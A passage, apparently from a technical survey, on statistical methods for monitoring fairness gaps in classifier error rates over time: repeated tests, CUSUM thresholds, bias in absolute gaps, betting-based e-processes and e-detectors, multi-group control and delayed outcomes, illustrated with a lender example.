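Now suppose that the classifier's true miss rate is 10% of defaulters in both groups all year. The monthly gap has a standard error of 3.2 points, so by the normal approximation it exceeds 5 points against B in about 5.7% of months. The chance that this happens at least once in twelve months is about 50%, so an auditor who failed the lender for any monthly gap above 5 points against B would fail a classifier with equal miss rates in about half of all years. The largest of the twelve gaps is about 5 points on average.

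Significance tests have the same problem if the auditor repeats them without correction. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. For 52 weekly tests the probability is 93%. Monitoring two error rates for ten groups every month means 240 tests a year, and the expected number of false alarms is 12. (Overlapping windows share cases, so their false alarms tend to come together.)

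This scatter is easily mistaken for real change. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested a fairness monitor on ten successive batches of 1,000 people from the Adult census data, and each batch produced either no alert or one. Sampling noise is a more likely explanation than the genuine variation the paper cites, because the Adult records all come from one census and no time passes between batches. The confidence intervals for the gap were also 7 to 11 points wide.

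Freedom to choose the window adds to the problem. Someone who tries many start dates and lengths can usually find a period in which B did badly, and an operator can find one in which B did well. Fixing the windows before seeing the results helps. Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) applies to a trailing window checked at a fixed set of dates. For one-sided tests on the lender's twelve months, this correction raises the gap that counts as significant from 5.2 points to 8.3. The next section covers tests built for continuous inspection, which correct for repeated looks in other ways.

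### Trading false alarms against delay

A monitor's average run length is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. A one-sided monthly test at the 5% level has an average run length of 1/0.05, or 20 months.

The table compares three such tests for group B. It assumes that both groups start with a miss rate of 10%, and that the gap opens at the start of a window and then stays constant.

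| Rule | Gap that raises an alarm | Average run length | Average delay, 3-point gap | Average delay, 5-point gap | Average delay, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 5% level | 5.2 points | 20 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Monthly, 1.7% level | 6.7 points | 60 months | 6.9 months | 3.1 months | 1.3 months |
| Quarterly, 5% level | 3.0 points | 60 months | 6.0 months | 3.6 months | 3.0 months |

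The stricter monthly test and the quarterly test have the same average run length, so their delays can be compared directly. The quarterly test detects a 3-point gap about a month sooner, but the stricter monthly test detects a 10-point gap well over a month sooner. A lender that can tolerate a false alarm every 20 months would do better with the first rule, except at the largest gap in the table, where the stricter monthly test is almost as fast.

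At the same test level, more frequent testing produces more frequent false alarms. At the 5% level, a quarterly test gives a false alarm once in five years on average, a monthly test once in 20 months and a weekly test once in 20 weeks. It is more useful to choose the average run length first and derive the threshold from it.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Many monitoring systems use fixed cut-offs instead. For example, the population stability index measures how far the distribution of cases across categories has moved. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the error rates of these cut-offs depend on the sample sizes and the number of categories. By the paper's formula, with five categories and no real change, the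 index exceeds 0.10 about 29% of the time when each sample has 100 cases, and almost never when each has 1,000.

Noise in the reference data also causes false alarms. Treating the reference sample as exact when it is no larger than the current one raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5% in Ba's five-category example, and from 5% to about 17% for a single error rate. A monitor that compares B's latest month with one earlier month has to allow for noise in both.

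*KAISEN* demonstrates the difficulty for a fairness monitor. It simulated patients for 16 diseases with three random seeds each, giving 48 runs. In each run, a CUSUM tracked the equalized odds difference between commercially insured patients and those with Medicaid or no insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows set the baseline, and the next twelve contained no change. After that, the simulation increasingly suppressed correct positive predictions for the disadvantaged group.

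The alarm threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation between baseline windows, with a minimum of 0.15.

| Threshold | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 windows |
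| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 windows |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms by more than 80% but lost three detections. The mean delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. These averages make the stricter threshold look better than it is, because they leave out the shifts it missed.

The false alarms and missed shifts came from different cohorts, although the totals suggest an ordinary trade-off. At 6 standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from seed 37, which missed no shifts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from seed 23. The average run length of 21 windows is not typical of any run, because 43 runs had no false alarm in twelve windows and the other five had one about every two windows.

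The monitor missed shifts because it sets a higher threshold when the baseline is noisier. Seed 23 had the noisiest baseline, with an average standard deviation of 0.054, compared with 0.048 for seed 11. Its average threshold was therefore higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.29, which made a shift already obscured by noise even harder to detect.

A baseline mean that is too low can easily cause false alarms. When the standard deviation between windows is about 0.05, the mean of eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005 that the CUSUM subtracts at each step. If the baseline is 0.03 below the true mean, the sum rises by 0.025 per window even though nothing has changed, and it passes the average threshold of 0.31 within 13 windows. The baselines for seed 37 were unusually low and variable, which fits this explanation.

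An organisation that tunes the multiplier on one hospital's data can therefore get mostly false alarms at a second hospital and mostly missed shifts at a third. *KAISEN* recommends fixing a target average run length in advance, calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the model will run, and recalibrating when that population changes. This advice is sound but hard to follow for a small group, because checking that false alarms come only once in 50 windows takes several hundred windows without real change, and 50 monthly windows cover four years.

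A monitor can avoid the baseline problem by comparing the gap with the tolerance. The CUSUM in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* adds up the part of the gap above 0.11 (the tolerance of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and raises an alarm when the sum passes 0.1. It can also detect a gap that has been too large since launch, but it still needs enough cases per window for the measured gap to be close to the true one.

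### Why absolute gaps look too large

Both of these monitors, like many fairness tools, track the size of a gap without its sign. In small samples the measured gap is too large on average because, as with the diabetes data, sampling errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If both of the lender's groups have a miss rate of 10%, the true gap is zero, but the absolute monthly gaps average about 0.8 standard errors, or 2.5 points. Averaging the absolute gaps over twelve months or more gives a steadier figure, but it stays around 2.5 points.

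The bias depends on the number of cases, so a change in that number can look like drift. If B shrank from 100 defaults a month to 25, the expected absolute gap would roughly double to 4.9 points. A CUSUM on absolute gaps could then raise an alarm even though the classifier's true error rates for the two groups were still equal.

The inflation grows with the number of groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity, including the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, overstate it. If ten groups each have 100 positives and a true miss rate of 10%, the measured gap averages about 9 percentage points.

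Bootstrap intervals don't solve the problem. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the measure each time. This adds noise to group rates that are already noisy, which inflates the recalculated disparities further. Lum and colleagues propose measuring disparity by the variance between group rates, because its inflation is simply the average sampling variance of the rates. Their estimator subtracts that amount and a second amount for the noise from resampling. On the Adult data, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after this correction.

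The bias can hide harm when an auditor compares two models. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu consider an operator who keeps updating a classifier and wants to know whether the updates have narrowed the gap. In each reporting period, the auditor runs the updated model and the frozen original on the same fresh cases and subtracts the frozen model's absolute gap from the updated model's. The auditor then averages these differences over all periods.

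Suppose the frozen model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other. The update has increased the gap by 5 points. The table shows what the auditor would find on average if the larger group has four times as many cases as the smaller one.

| Relevant cases per period, smaller group | Bias in the frozen model's gap | Bias in the updated model's gap | Average estimate of the 5-point increase |
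|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 points | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 0.04 points | 3.0 points |

The frozen model's true gap is zero, so taking the absolute value of its estimate always overstates the gap. With 500 cases, the updated model's 5-point gap is two standard errors from zero, so its estimate rarely changes sign. The auditor therefore subtracts too much. Averaging over ten periods gives the same mean estimate of 3 points with less scatter. In 2,000 simulated audits with 500 cases and ten periods, a standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. It still led to the right verdict, an increase of more than half a point, in 58% of audits, and never to a wrong one.

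The choice of interval method can change an audit's verdict on the same data. In another simulation, Ceross and Zhu audited 20 update histories 100 times each, with drift in one subgroup and 1,250 observations per period. Percentile intervals, which run between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled estimates, gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones. "Basic" intervals, which are the percentile intervals reflected around the original estimate, gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones. In 13 of those 43, the verdict was that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. Most audits were inconclusive with either method. The two kinds of interval have the same width, so an auditor can't judge their reliability by their width.

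Signed gaps have no such bias, though they can cancel over time. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting each window's signed gap with its standard error, next to each group's rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a gap beyond what noise can explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. This prevents most false disparities but understates real ones. With the normal intervals used here, the lender's gaps of 8, 12 and 16 points in the last three months would score 0.2, 3.6 and 7.2.

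### What a pass means

A model may pass only because the test had too few cases to detect a large gap, so an auditor should report the minimum detectable gap next to the result. *KAISEN* calculates it as 2.8 standard errors, using the number of actual positives in the smallest group. The equalized odds difference between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, which made the minimum detectable gap 0.33, so the nonsignificant result is not evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

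The size of a gap is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In the same benchmark, the racial gap averaged 0.27 and was significant for 11 of 16 diseases, while a gap of 0.19 by food security was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positives, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable size raised the rank correlation with the number of significant results from 0.56 to 0.78. This ratio is still a rough measure. Twelve attributes had gaps below their minimum detectable size, yet seven of them had significant gaps for every disease, probably in part because the formula for the minimum considers only the smallest group.

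Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity that can reach significance for each group size. Suppose a classifier misses half of all positives and a group has four positives in a window. The chance of missing all four is 1 in 16, or 6%, so even a 100% miss rate would not be significant at the 5% level.

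A common response is to leave small groups out. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* set a minimum of 500 people per group for its test on the Adult data. This excluded two racial groups with 311 and 271 members, and the measured gap in positive predictions fell from 33.0 to 28.8 points. The paper describes the excluded groups as noisy, but a rate from 271 people has a standard error of at most 3 points, which is small compared with a 33-point gap. Lum and colleagues warn that such rules may further marginalise already marginalised groups. It is better to keep small groups in the report, describe any group without a significant gap as unresolved, and publish its number of cases, interval and minimum detectable gap.

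The meaning of a pass also depends on which mistake the test is designed to avoid. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. Certification requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, because a false accusation can do serious harm. Screening accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations, and an alert only calls for further investigation. For certification, the false alarm rate is at most 5% when the true gap equals the tolerance, and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. Their screening tests have a false alarm rate of about 5% even for small gaps, and a higher rate when the gap equals the tolerance.

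The simulated audits each had 1,000 observations divided among 26 groups, or about 38 per group. The tolerance was a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Simulated situation | Certification | Screening | More sensitive screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparity: audits with any false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| All groups exactly at the tolerance: audits with any false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| All groups 0.25 above the tolerance: share detected | 29% | 32% | 59% |
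| All groups 0.5 above the tolerance: share detected | 91% | 89% | 95% |

The certification test missed 71% of the groups whose disparity was double the tolerance, so passing it is weak evidence that a group this small is within tolerance. The more sensitive screening test detected twice as many of these groups as certification did. The other screening test offers little benefit here because it detected hardly more violations than certification and gave many more false flags. Tang and colleagues adjusted all three tests for the number of groups, but they do not claim that the adjustment controls false flags for the screening tests.

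The verdict also depends on the tolerance. In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues compared how often defendants with a high risk score went on to reoffend. At the 90% confidence level, the share was at least 2.5 points higher among Black defendants than among White defendants. The test therefore certifies a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points.

Amazon's commercial tool SageMaker Clarify has a rule that resembles certification. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, it raises an alert when a window's confidence interval falls entirely outside an allowed range. With monthly windows, 95% intervals and an allowed range of 5 points either way, the lender would get its first alert in December if the measured gaps matched the true ones. The classifier would have passed in October and November, even though both gaps were well over 5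 points. The November gap was 12 points, but its interval began at 3.6, within the allowed range.

Proof of compliance is a stricter requirement because the whole interval has to lie within the tolerance. The lender's monthly data can't meet this requirement for group B. Even if both measured miss rates were exactly 10%, the interval would run from −6.2 to 6.2 points. B would need at least 154 defaults in a window for such an interval to fit within 5 points. The annual interval, from −0.7 to 3.0 points, fits, so the lender can prove that its average gap for the year was within tolerance. However, the December interval, from 7.2 to 24.8 points, lies entirely above the tolerance, which proves that the gap was too large at the end of the year.

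## Tests that remain valid under continuous inspection

Repeating a 5% test after every new default would soon give the lender a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction helps only if the lender decides in advance how many checks to make. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that lets an auditor look at the result after every case and stop at any point, while keeping the chance of ever rejecting a fair classifier to at most 5%.

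### Betting on the next pair

The auditor plays a game with imaginary money, starting with a wealth of 1. Each round compares one defaulter from group A with one from group B. Let g be 1 if the classifier missed only the defaulter from B, −1 if it missed only the one from A, and 0 if it missed both or neither. Before seeing the pair, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. Then

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λg)

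With a stake of 0.5, the wealth rises by 50% when the classifier misses only B's defaulter and falls by 50% when it misses only A's. A negative stake is a bet that A has the higher miss rate. The auditor rejects the hypothesis of equal miss rates when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

If the miss rates are equal, g is as likely to be 1 as −1, so every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. An auditor who stops on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of no more than 1, because the game is fair. Since wealth can't be negative, this expected wealth is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, so that chance is at most 1 in 20. The argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, so the 5% limit covers all of them together.

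Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a running quantity that is never negative and whose expected value whenever one stops is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

Take the lender's December rates, 10% for A and 26% for B. The classifier misses only B's defaulter in 23.4% of pairs (0.26 × 0.90) and only A's in 7.4% (0.74 × 0.10). With a stake of 0.5, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

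0.234 × ln 1.5 + 0.074 × ln 0.5 = 0.044 per pair

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the test needs roughly 70 pairs on average, or three weeks of B's defaults, with a standard deviation of about 50 pairs.

Pairing defaults one for one leaves most of A's unused, since A has nine for each of B's. In an appendix, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor wait for a case from the rarer group, then bet by comparing it with the average of the other group's cases since the last bet. If each of B's defaulters is compared with the average of nine from A, the auditor needs about 52 rounds instead of the 70 pairs.

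*Who Drifted* (2026) compares an e-process with more familiar methods for monitoring the automated judges that score language models' answers. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation at the 5% level, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams without drift on one data set and 67% on another. A calibrated Page-Hinkley detector kept to its intended false alarm rate but missed a subtle change that the e-process detected.

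The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything the auditor has already seen. If a factory closure causes a cluster of missed defaults in B, one miss makes the next more likely, so a bet against B is favourable for a while. The test could then reject even though the two groups have the same long-run error rate.

### Choosing the stake

A stake that is too large loses money even when the gap is real. If A's miss rate is 10% and B's is 15%, a stake of 0.5 reduces the logarithm of the wealth by 0.004 per pair on average. The best stake is about 0.23, at which the test needs about 520 pairs. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so the stake has to adapt.

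Chugg and colleagues set the stake using Online Newton Step. The stake starts at zero and moves in the direction of each new difference, by an amount that shrinks as unequal pairs accumulate. It stays between -0.5 and 0.5. The first unequal pair moves it to one of these limits, so the early stakes swing before they settle. The false alarm guarantee holds throughout because the auditor sets the stake before seeing each pair.

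They prove that the test eventually rejects any constant gap Δ, and that the expected number of pairs grows at most like (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)). Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples this bound. The bound is less useful for planning an audit, because with the constants from their proof it is about 37,000 pairs for a 16-point gap.

If the data run out before the wealth reaches 20, the auditor can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least U/α. With a final wealth of 10, this rejects half the time. This step is valid and makes the test more powerful, but a regulator might not accept a verdict that depends on a random draw. The auditor also cannot continue the test with more data after using it.

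The method also works on data collected for another purpose, as long as the auditor knows how likely each kind of case was to enter the sample. The auditor weights each case by its population share divided by its sampling share, and scales down the bets according to the largest weight so that the wealth can't become negative. If salaried borrowers appear at half their true share, their weight is 2, the bets must be half as large as with a representative sample, and the bound on the number of pairs rises about fourfold.

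### Allowing for a tolerance

A test of exact equality will eventually reject almost any classifier. With the best stake, it would tend to reject the lender's classifier in mid-June, because the miss rate in the first half of the year is 10% for A's defaulters and 6% for B's. That gap is within the 5-point tolerance, and B is the better-served group.

To test whether B's miss rate exceeds A's by more than a tolerance ε, the auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(g − ε). The wealth now shrinks slightly even when the classifier treats the pair alike. With a tolerance of 5 points and a stake of about 0.37, the December rates give an average log growth of 0.021 per pair, so the test needs roughly 140 pairs, twice as many as before. To test in both directions, the auditor splits the initial wealth between two games and rejects if either game's wealth grows by a factor of 2/α, or 40, which takes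 about 175 pairs.

The stake must not go below zero in this version. If the true gap is zero, g − ε averages −5 points, so a negative stake increases the wealth on average, and the wealth can reach the threshold even though the classifier is within tolerance. The paper's range of stakes includes negative values, so an implementation that follows it literally would lose the guarantee. Setting negative stakes to zero restores the guarantee.

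### Gaps that open late

The game itself needs no modification for drift. Chugg and colleagues change only the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that there is no gap at any time, which allows both groups' error rates to move as long as they move together. A recession that makes defaults harder to predict for everyone therefore causes no false alarms. Nor does an expansion that brings in most of B's cases later in the year, although it produced a 6-point pooled gap earlier, because each bet compares cases from about the same time. (This breaks down if one group's cases wait so long for a partner that conditions have changed.)

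The alternative hypothesis is that a gap opens at some point and never closes. If the gap stays above some minimum size, the test is certain to reject eventually, and the bound on the expected time to rejection is the start of the drift plus the same expression as for a constant gap. Neither hypothesis covers a gap that opens and later closes. Chugg and colleagues say that requiring a test to catch every such episode would demand too much of the wealth's growth, though their test will in practice reject if the gap lasts long enough. A 16-point gap that opens for three months every winter gives the lender about 300 pairs each time, which is plenty, but a group with 10 defaults a month supplies only 30 over the same period.

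The direction of the gap also matters, although the paper's condition uses the gap's absolute size. If the worse-served group kept changing from week to week, the auditor would lose the latest winnings with each reversal.

In their experiment with drift, Chugg and colleagues ran the betting test on US census data, using a fair model for 400 steps and then a random forest that violated equal opportunity. They compared it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to find out how large a gap chance alone would produce. Repeating the permutation test on successive batches without correction gave a very high false alarm rate. With a correction that halves the significance level for each new batch, the permutation test was slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its intended false alarm rate, but the corrected permutation test still exceeded its own in a fair number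 of runs, because shuffling is valid only when the order of the data doesn't matter.

All the tests took longer to reject than they did without the initial fair period. The difficulty of the task is unclear because the paper gives the unfair model's gap as about 1.0 in one place and 1.1 in another, and two rates can't differ by more than 1. If the gap was close to 1, a test with a stake of 0.5 would reach a wealth of 20 in eight pairs. An abrupt switch after 400 steps is also much easier to detect than a slow decline after years of fair treatment.

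The lender's year shows how badly a cumulative test can do. Suppose the auditor starts the 5-point test in January with a fixed stake of 0.37. Until June B is better served than A, so the wealth typically shrinks by about 4.5% with each pair. By the end of September it is far below a trillionth of its starting value. The bets become profitable in November, but they first have to make up the earlier losses. If B's miss rate stayed at 26%, the wealth would not reach 20 until about 18 months after the end of the year. As in the pooled audit, B's good months offset its bad ones.

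An adaptive stake avoids most of these losses by staying close to zero while there is nothing to win, but it also becomes slow to change. Suppose both groups have a miss rate of 10% for a year, which gives 1,200 pairs, of which about 216 are unequal. The next unequal pair then moves the stake by only 0.01. If B's miss rate now jumps to 26%, the test of exact equality needs about 180 pairs to reject, even if its wealth is still 1 when the gap opens. After ten years of equal miss rates, it needs about 500.

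### Restarting the evidence

One remedy is to start a new test every quarter. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year at 5%, the auditor allows each quarterly test a 1.25% chance, which raises the threshold from 20 to 80. At December's rates, the test of exact equality then needs about 100 pairs and the test with a tolerance needs about 207. A quarter has roughly 300 pairs. If a gap opens halfway through a quarter, the auditor may not detect it until the next test.

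Shin and colleagues restart at every observation. In their e-detector, a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins the game each time a pair arrives, and the auditor tracks the total wealth M of all the bettors so far:

new M = (old M + 1) × (1 + λg)

Bettors who joined in spring have lost nearly everything by autumn, but those who join in November start with a new stake. If there has never been a gap, none of them can expect a profit, so their expected total is at most the number of bettors who have joined. If the alarm is set at a total of 6,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 6,000 pairs on average, or five years of B's defaults. This guarantee on the average run length doesn't require a baseline period to calibrate the threshold, and that calibration is where the KAISEN monitor failed.

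The sum is a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which is closely related to CUSUM. A CUSUM version uses only the richest bettor's wealth. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the auditor has no good model of the data before the change, because at the same threshold it has the same guarantee and never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM version. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, describes e-detectors as the first change detectors with proven control of the average run length for many problems where the form of the data's distribution is unknown.

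In a demonstration, Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They set the average run length at 1,000 games or more, and their null hypothesis was that the team was losing by an average of at least one point per game. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. They had to assume that no game's margin exceeded 80 points, but they did not have to model the scores. Similarly, an auditor can define the normal state as any gap up to the tolerance, without knowing either group's error rate.

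With the tolerance, a stake of 0.37 and a threshold of 6,000, the lender's e-detector would raise an alarm by late March if B's miss rate stayed at 26%. The cumulative test with the same stake would take over a year longer. The pooled gap passes 5 points in May.

An e-detector needs a higher threshold than the original test and gives a weaker guarantee. It may eventually raise a false alarm, whereas the original test has a 95% chance of never doing so. An auditor who wants both restarts and the stronger guarantee can give later bettors less money, so that the starting money of all bettors totals no more than 1. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example in which the bettor who joins at pair j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)). A bettor who joins at the 900th pair starts with about a millionth and has to multiply it by correspondingly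 more to reach the threshold. The delay in detecting a gap therefore grows with the logarithm of the time at which the gap opens.

The table shows approximately how many pairs arrive between the gap opening and the alarm, for miss rates of 10% and 26% and the same stakes as before.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Pairs, exact equality | Pairs, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, started when the gap opens | 5% chance of ever having one | 70 | 140 |
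| E-detector | Average run length of at least 6,000 pairs | 200 | 410 |
| Weighted restarts, gap opens at pair 900 | 5% chance of ever having one | 380 | 780 |
| Weighted restarts, gap opens at pair 12,000 | 5% chance of ever having one | 500 | 1,030 |

The first row can't be achieved in practice, because nobody knows when the gap will open. The restart figures are slightly pessimistic, since they count only the bettor who joins at the right moment. They also assume a suitable stake, but an auditor who doesn't know the size of the gap can run e-detectors with several different stakes and average them, which Shin and colleagues show to be valid. With five stakes, the test of exact equality needs at most about 37 more pairs.

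For a system that will run for years, the e-detector seems the better choice. An operator can accept a false alarm every five years, but with weighted restarts and a tolerance, a group of B's size would wait eight to ten months for an alarm. The stronger guarantee is better when an alarm amounts to a public accusation.

### Running intervals for a moving gap

An alarm shows that there has been a gap, but not how large it is now. After each observation, the monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) instead reports an interval for the current difference between two groups.

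The paper explains the method with a coin whose bias changes by a known amount after every toss, up after heads and down after tails. Averaging the raw tosses would mix different biases. The monitor instead subtracts from each toss the total change up to that point, which makes each toss an estimate of the initial bias. Old tosses are then as informative as new ones, so the monitor averages all these estimates and adds back the total change to date to estimate the current bias.

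The method depends on a "change function" that converts each observation into the exact change in the group's average. In the lending example, a borrower's credit score rises by 1 after a repaid loan and falls by 1 after a default, so the average score of a group of N people rises or falls by 1/N. The monitor needs no information about the bank's policy or about how likely people are to repay.

Error rates rarely come with such a function. From September, B's miss rate rises by 0.04 points per default, but the lender doesn't know this in advance. If it did, it could use the whole year's cases to estimate the December gap, with a margin of about 5.7 points either way. Assuming the wrong rate would bias the estimate without widening the interval. If the lender assumed a rise of 0.03 points per default over 400 defaults, an estimate from those cases would be about 2 points too low. The monitor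 is much better suited to systems whose own decisions change the population by a known rule than to a classifier in a recession.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in simulations of lending. The intervals followed the true gap in average credit scores, and each update took about 3 microseconds. Over time, a bank that only maximised its reward left a smaller gap in scores than one that enforced equal opportunity in each decision.

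The intervals also have a weaker guarantee than a betting test. Each interval has a fixed probability, such as 95%, of being correct at its own moment, which Cano and colleagues call pointwise soundness. Over an unlimited run, such a monitor is almost certain to be wrong at least once, so an auditor who acts the first time the interval lies outside the tolerance is testing repeatedly without correction. A uniformly sound monitor has a 95% probability of being correct at all moments simultaneously, so it allows continuous inspection but requires wider intervals.

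*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides uniformly sound monitors, whose guarantee holds under continuous inspection, but only for systems that don't drift. It models the system as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state, and assumes those probabilities stay fixed. If the monitor observes only part of the state, for example an applicant's group but not the credit score, the guarantee also requires that the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour and that there is a known limit on how long its starting point affects it. The 2023 monitor can follow a changing gap but has no guarantee for continuous inspection.

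Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can solve the general problem without some assumption about change. An auditor who can't justify a change function can more realistically combine an e-detector for the alarm with a recent window for estimating the size of the gap.

### Many groups at once

With ten groups, Chugg and colleagues play nine games, each between two neighbouring groups on a list, and raise the threshold from 20 to 9 × 20 = 180. The number of pairs needed depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so detecting a 16-point gap like the lender's between two neighbours takes about 120 pairs instead of 70. Comparing only neighbours can split a large gap into small ones, however. If five successive groups have miss rates of 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, the largest gap is 16 points, but each game compares groups only 4 points apart. Comparing every group with one reference group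 avoids this and takes no more games.

When there are many groups, auditors often prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that were flagged by mistake. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for a fixed data set. It computes a p-value for each group by resampling and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which loosens the threshold for each group when many groups have small p-values. The guarantee holds approximately in large samples and covers a single analysis.

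The counterpart for continuous inspection is e-BH, which uses each group's wealth instead of a p-value. With K groups, it finds the largest r for which the r wealthiest groups each have at least K/(αr), and flags those groups. For 20 groups and a 5% limit, a single group needs a wealth of 400 to be flagged alone, but four groups qualify together if each has at least 100. The groups may overlap or depend on each other in any way, which matters because the same person can belong to several.

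Searching many groups requires less extra data than one might expect. For the 192,099 combinations of attributes that DriftInspector monitored, a lone group would need a wealth of 3.8 million. At the lender's December rates, that takes about 350 pairs, five times as many as when monitoring a single group. The main obstacle is the time it takes a group with 1% of the cases to supply that many pairs.

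False discovery control is hard to reconcile with e-detectors. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if no group has changed, such a monitor eventually raises an alarm, and an auditor who stops to report it has flagged only unchanged groups. Making false alarms rarer delays that report, but every group flagged in it is still a false discovery.

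An auditor who monitors many groups continuously can limit false discoveries in two ways. The first is to use e-processes with weighted restarts, which keep the false discovery rate within its limit whenever the auditor stops, but react slowly to late changes. The second is to let the limit grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring, which allows the auditor to use e-detectors. To keep the rate below 5% over a year of 1,200 pairs for each of 20 groups, an e-detector must reach 480,000 to flag one group alone, which takes about 300 pairs at December's rates. In simulations with 100 streams, e-detectors reported more true changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM procedure corrected for the length of monitoring. Bayesian methods did better when changes followed the pattern they assumed in advance.

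*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to test whether a model performs well enough in every subgroup above a minimum size. Like SHIFT, the test can reject that hypothesis without finding the worst subgroup. But it compares performance with a fixed standard, so it can miss a growing gap between two groups that both meet the standard.

*E-FairDrift*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines subgroup search with continuous testing. It targets small groups defined by several attributes at once, including groups that the operator has not recorded. The method looks for candidate subgroups in signals such as the model's internal representations, confidence and errors. It then runs one e-process for each candidate and uses e-BH to decide which to flag. If true outcomes are scarce, it samples cases for labelling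 and weights them by the inverse of their chance of selection. Any method of this kind must choose its candidates before it sees the cases used to test them, because bets on the same cases that revealed a badly served group would not be fair.

E-FairDrift detected harmful drift in 53% of streams at medium severity and 77% at high severity. It did much better than monitoring the whole population. It also came close to a monitor that was given the hidden groups, which suggests that most of its remaining misses come from too little evidence within the groups, not from failing to find them. None of the methods raised an alarm in 30 runs without drift, which the paper treats as a sanity check. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because a method that raised a false alarm in 5% of runs would still have a 21% chance of raising none in 30. The misses are the larger concern for an auditor, since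 23% of the streams with high-severity drift produced no alarm.

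## Late labels, missing group records and changes in case mix

The methods described so far assume that the auditor learns each borrower's outcome and group soon after the classifier makes its prediction. But a lender may have to wait a year for outcomes, may never see them for some people, and may have no record of people's groups.

### How long outcomes take

An advertiser knows within minutes whether someone clicked on an ad. A hospital has to wait 30 days to know that a patient wasn't readmitted in that time, and a lender may need a year to find out who defaults. If every outcome takes equally long to arrive, detection is delayed by the same amount. The table shows the effect on the stricter monthly test from the section on windows, which takes 3.1 months on average to detect a 5-point gap when B has 100 positives a month.

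| Outcome | Wait | Average time from gap to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | Minutes | 3.1 months |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 month | 4.1 months |
| Default within a year | 12 months | 15.1 months |

A better detector can shorten only the 3.1 months. During the year's wait, a 5-point gap means about 60 additional missed defaulters in group B. The lender could instead track missed payments, which appear within a month or two, but the classifier may miss late payers and defaulters at different rates.

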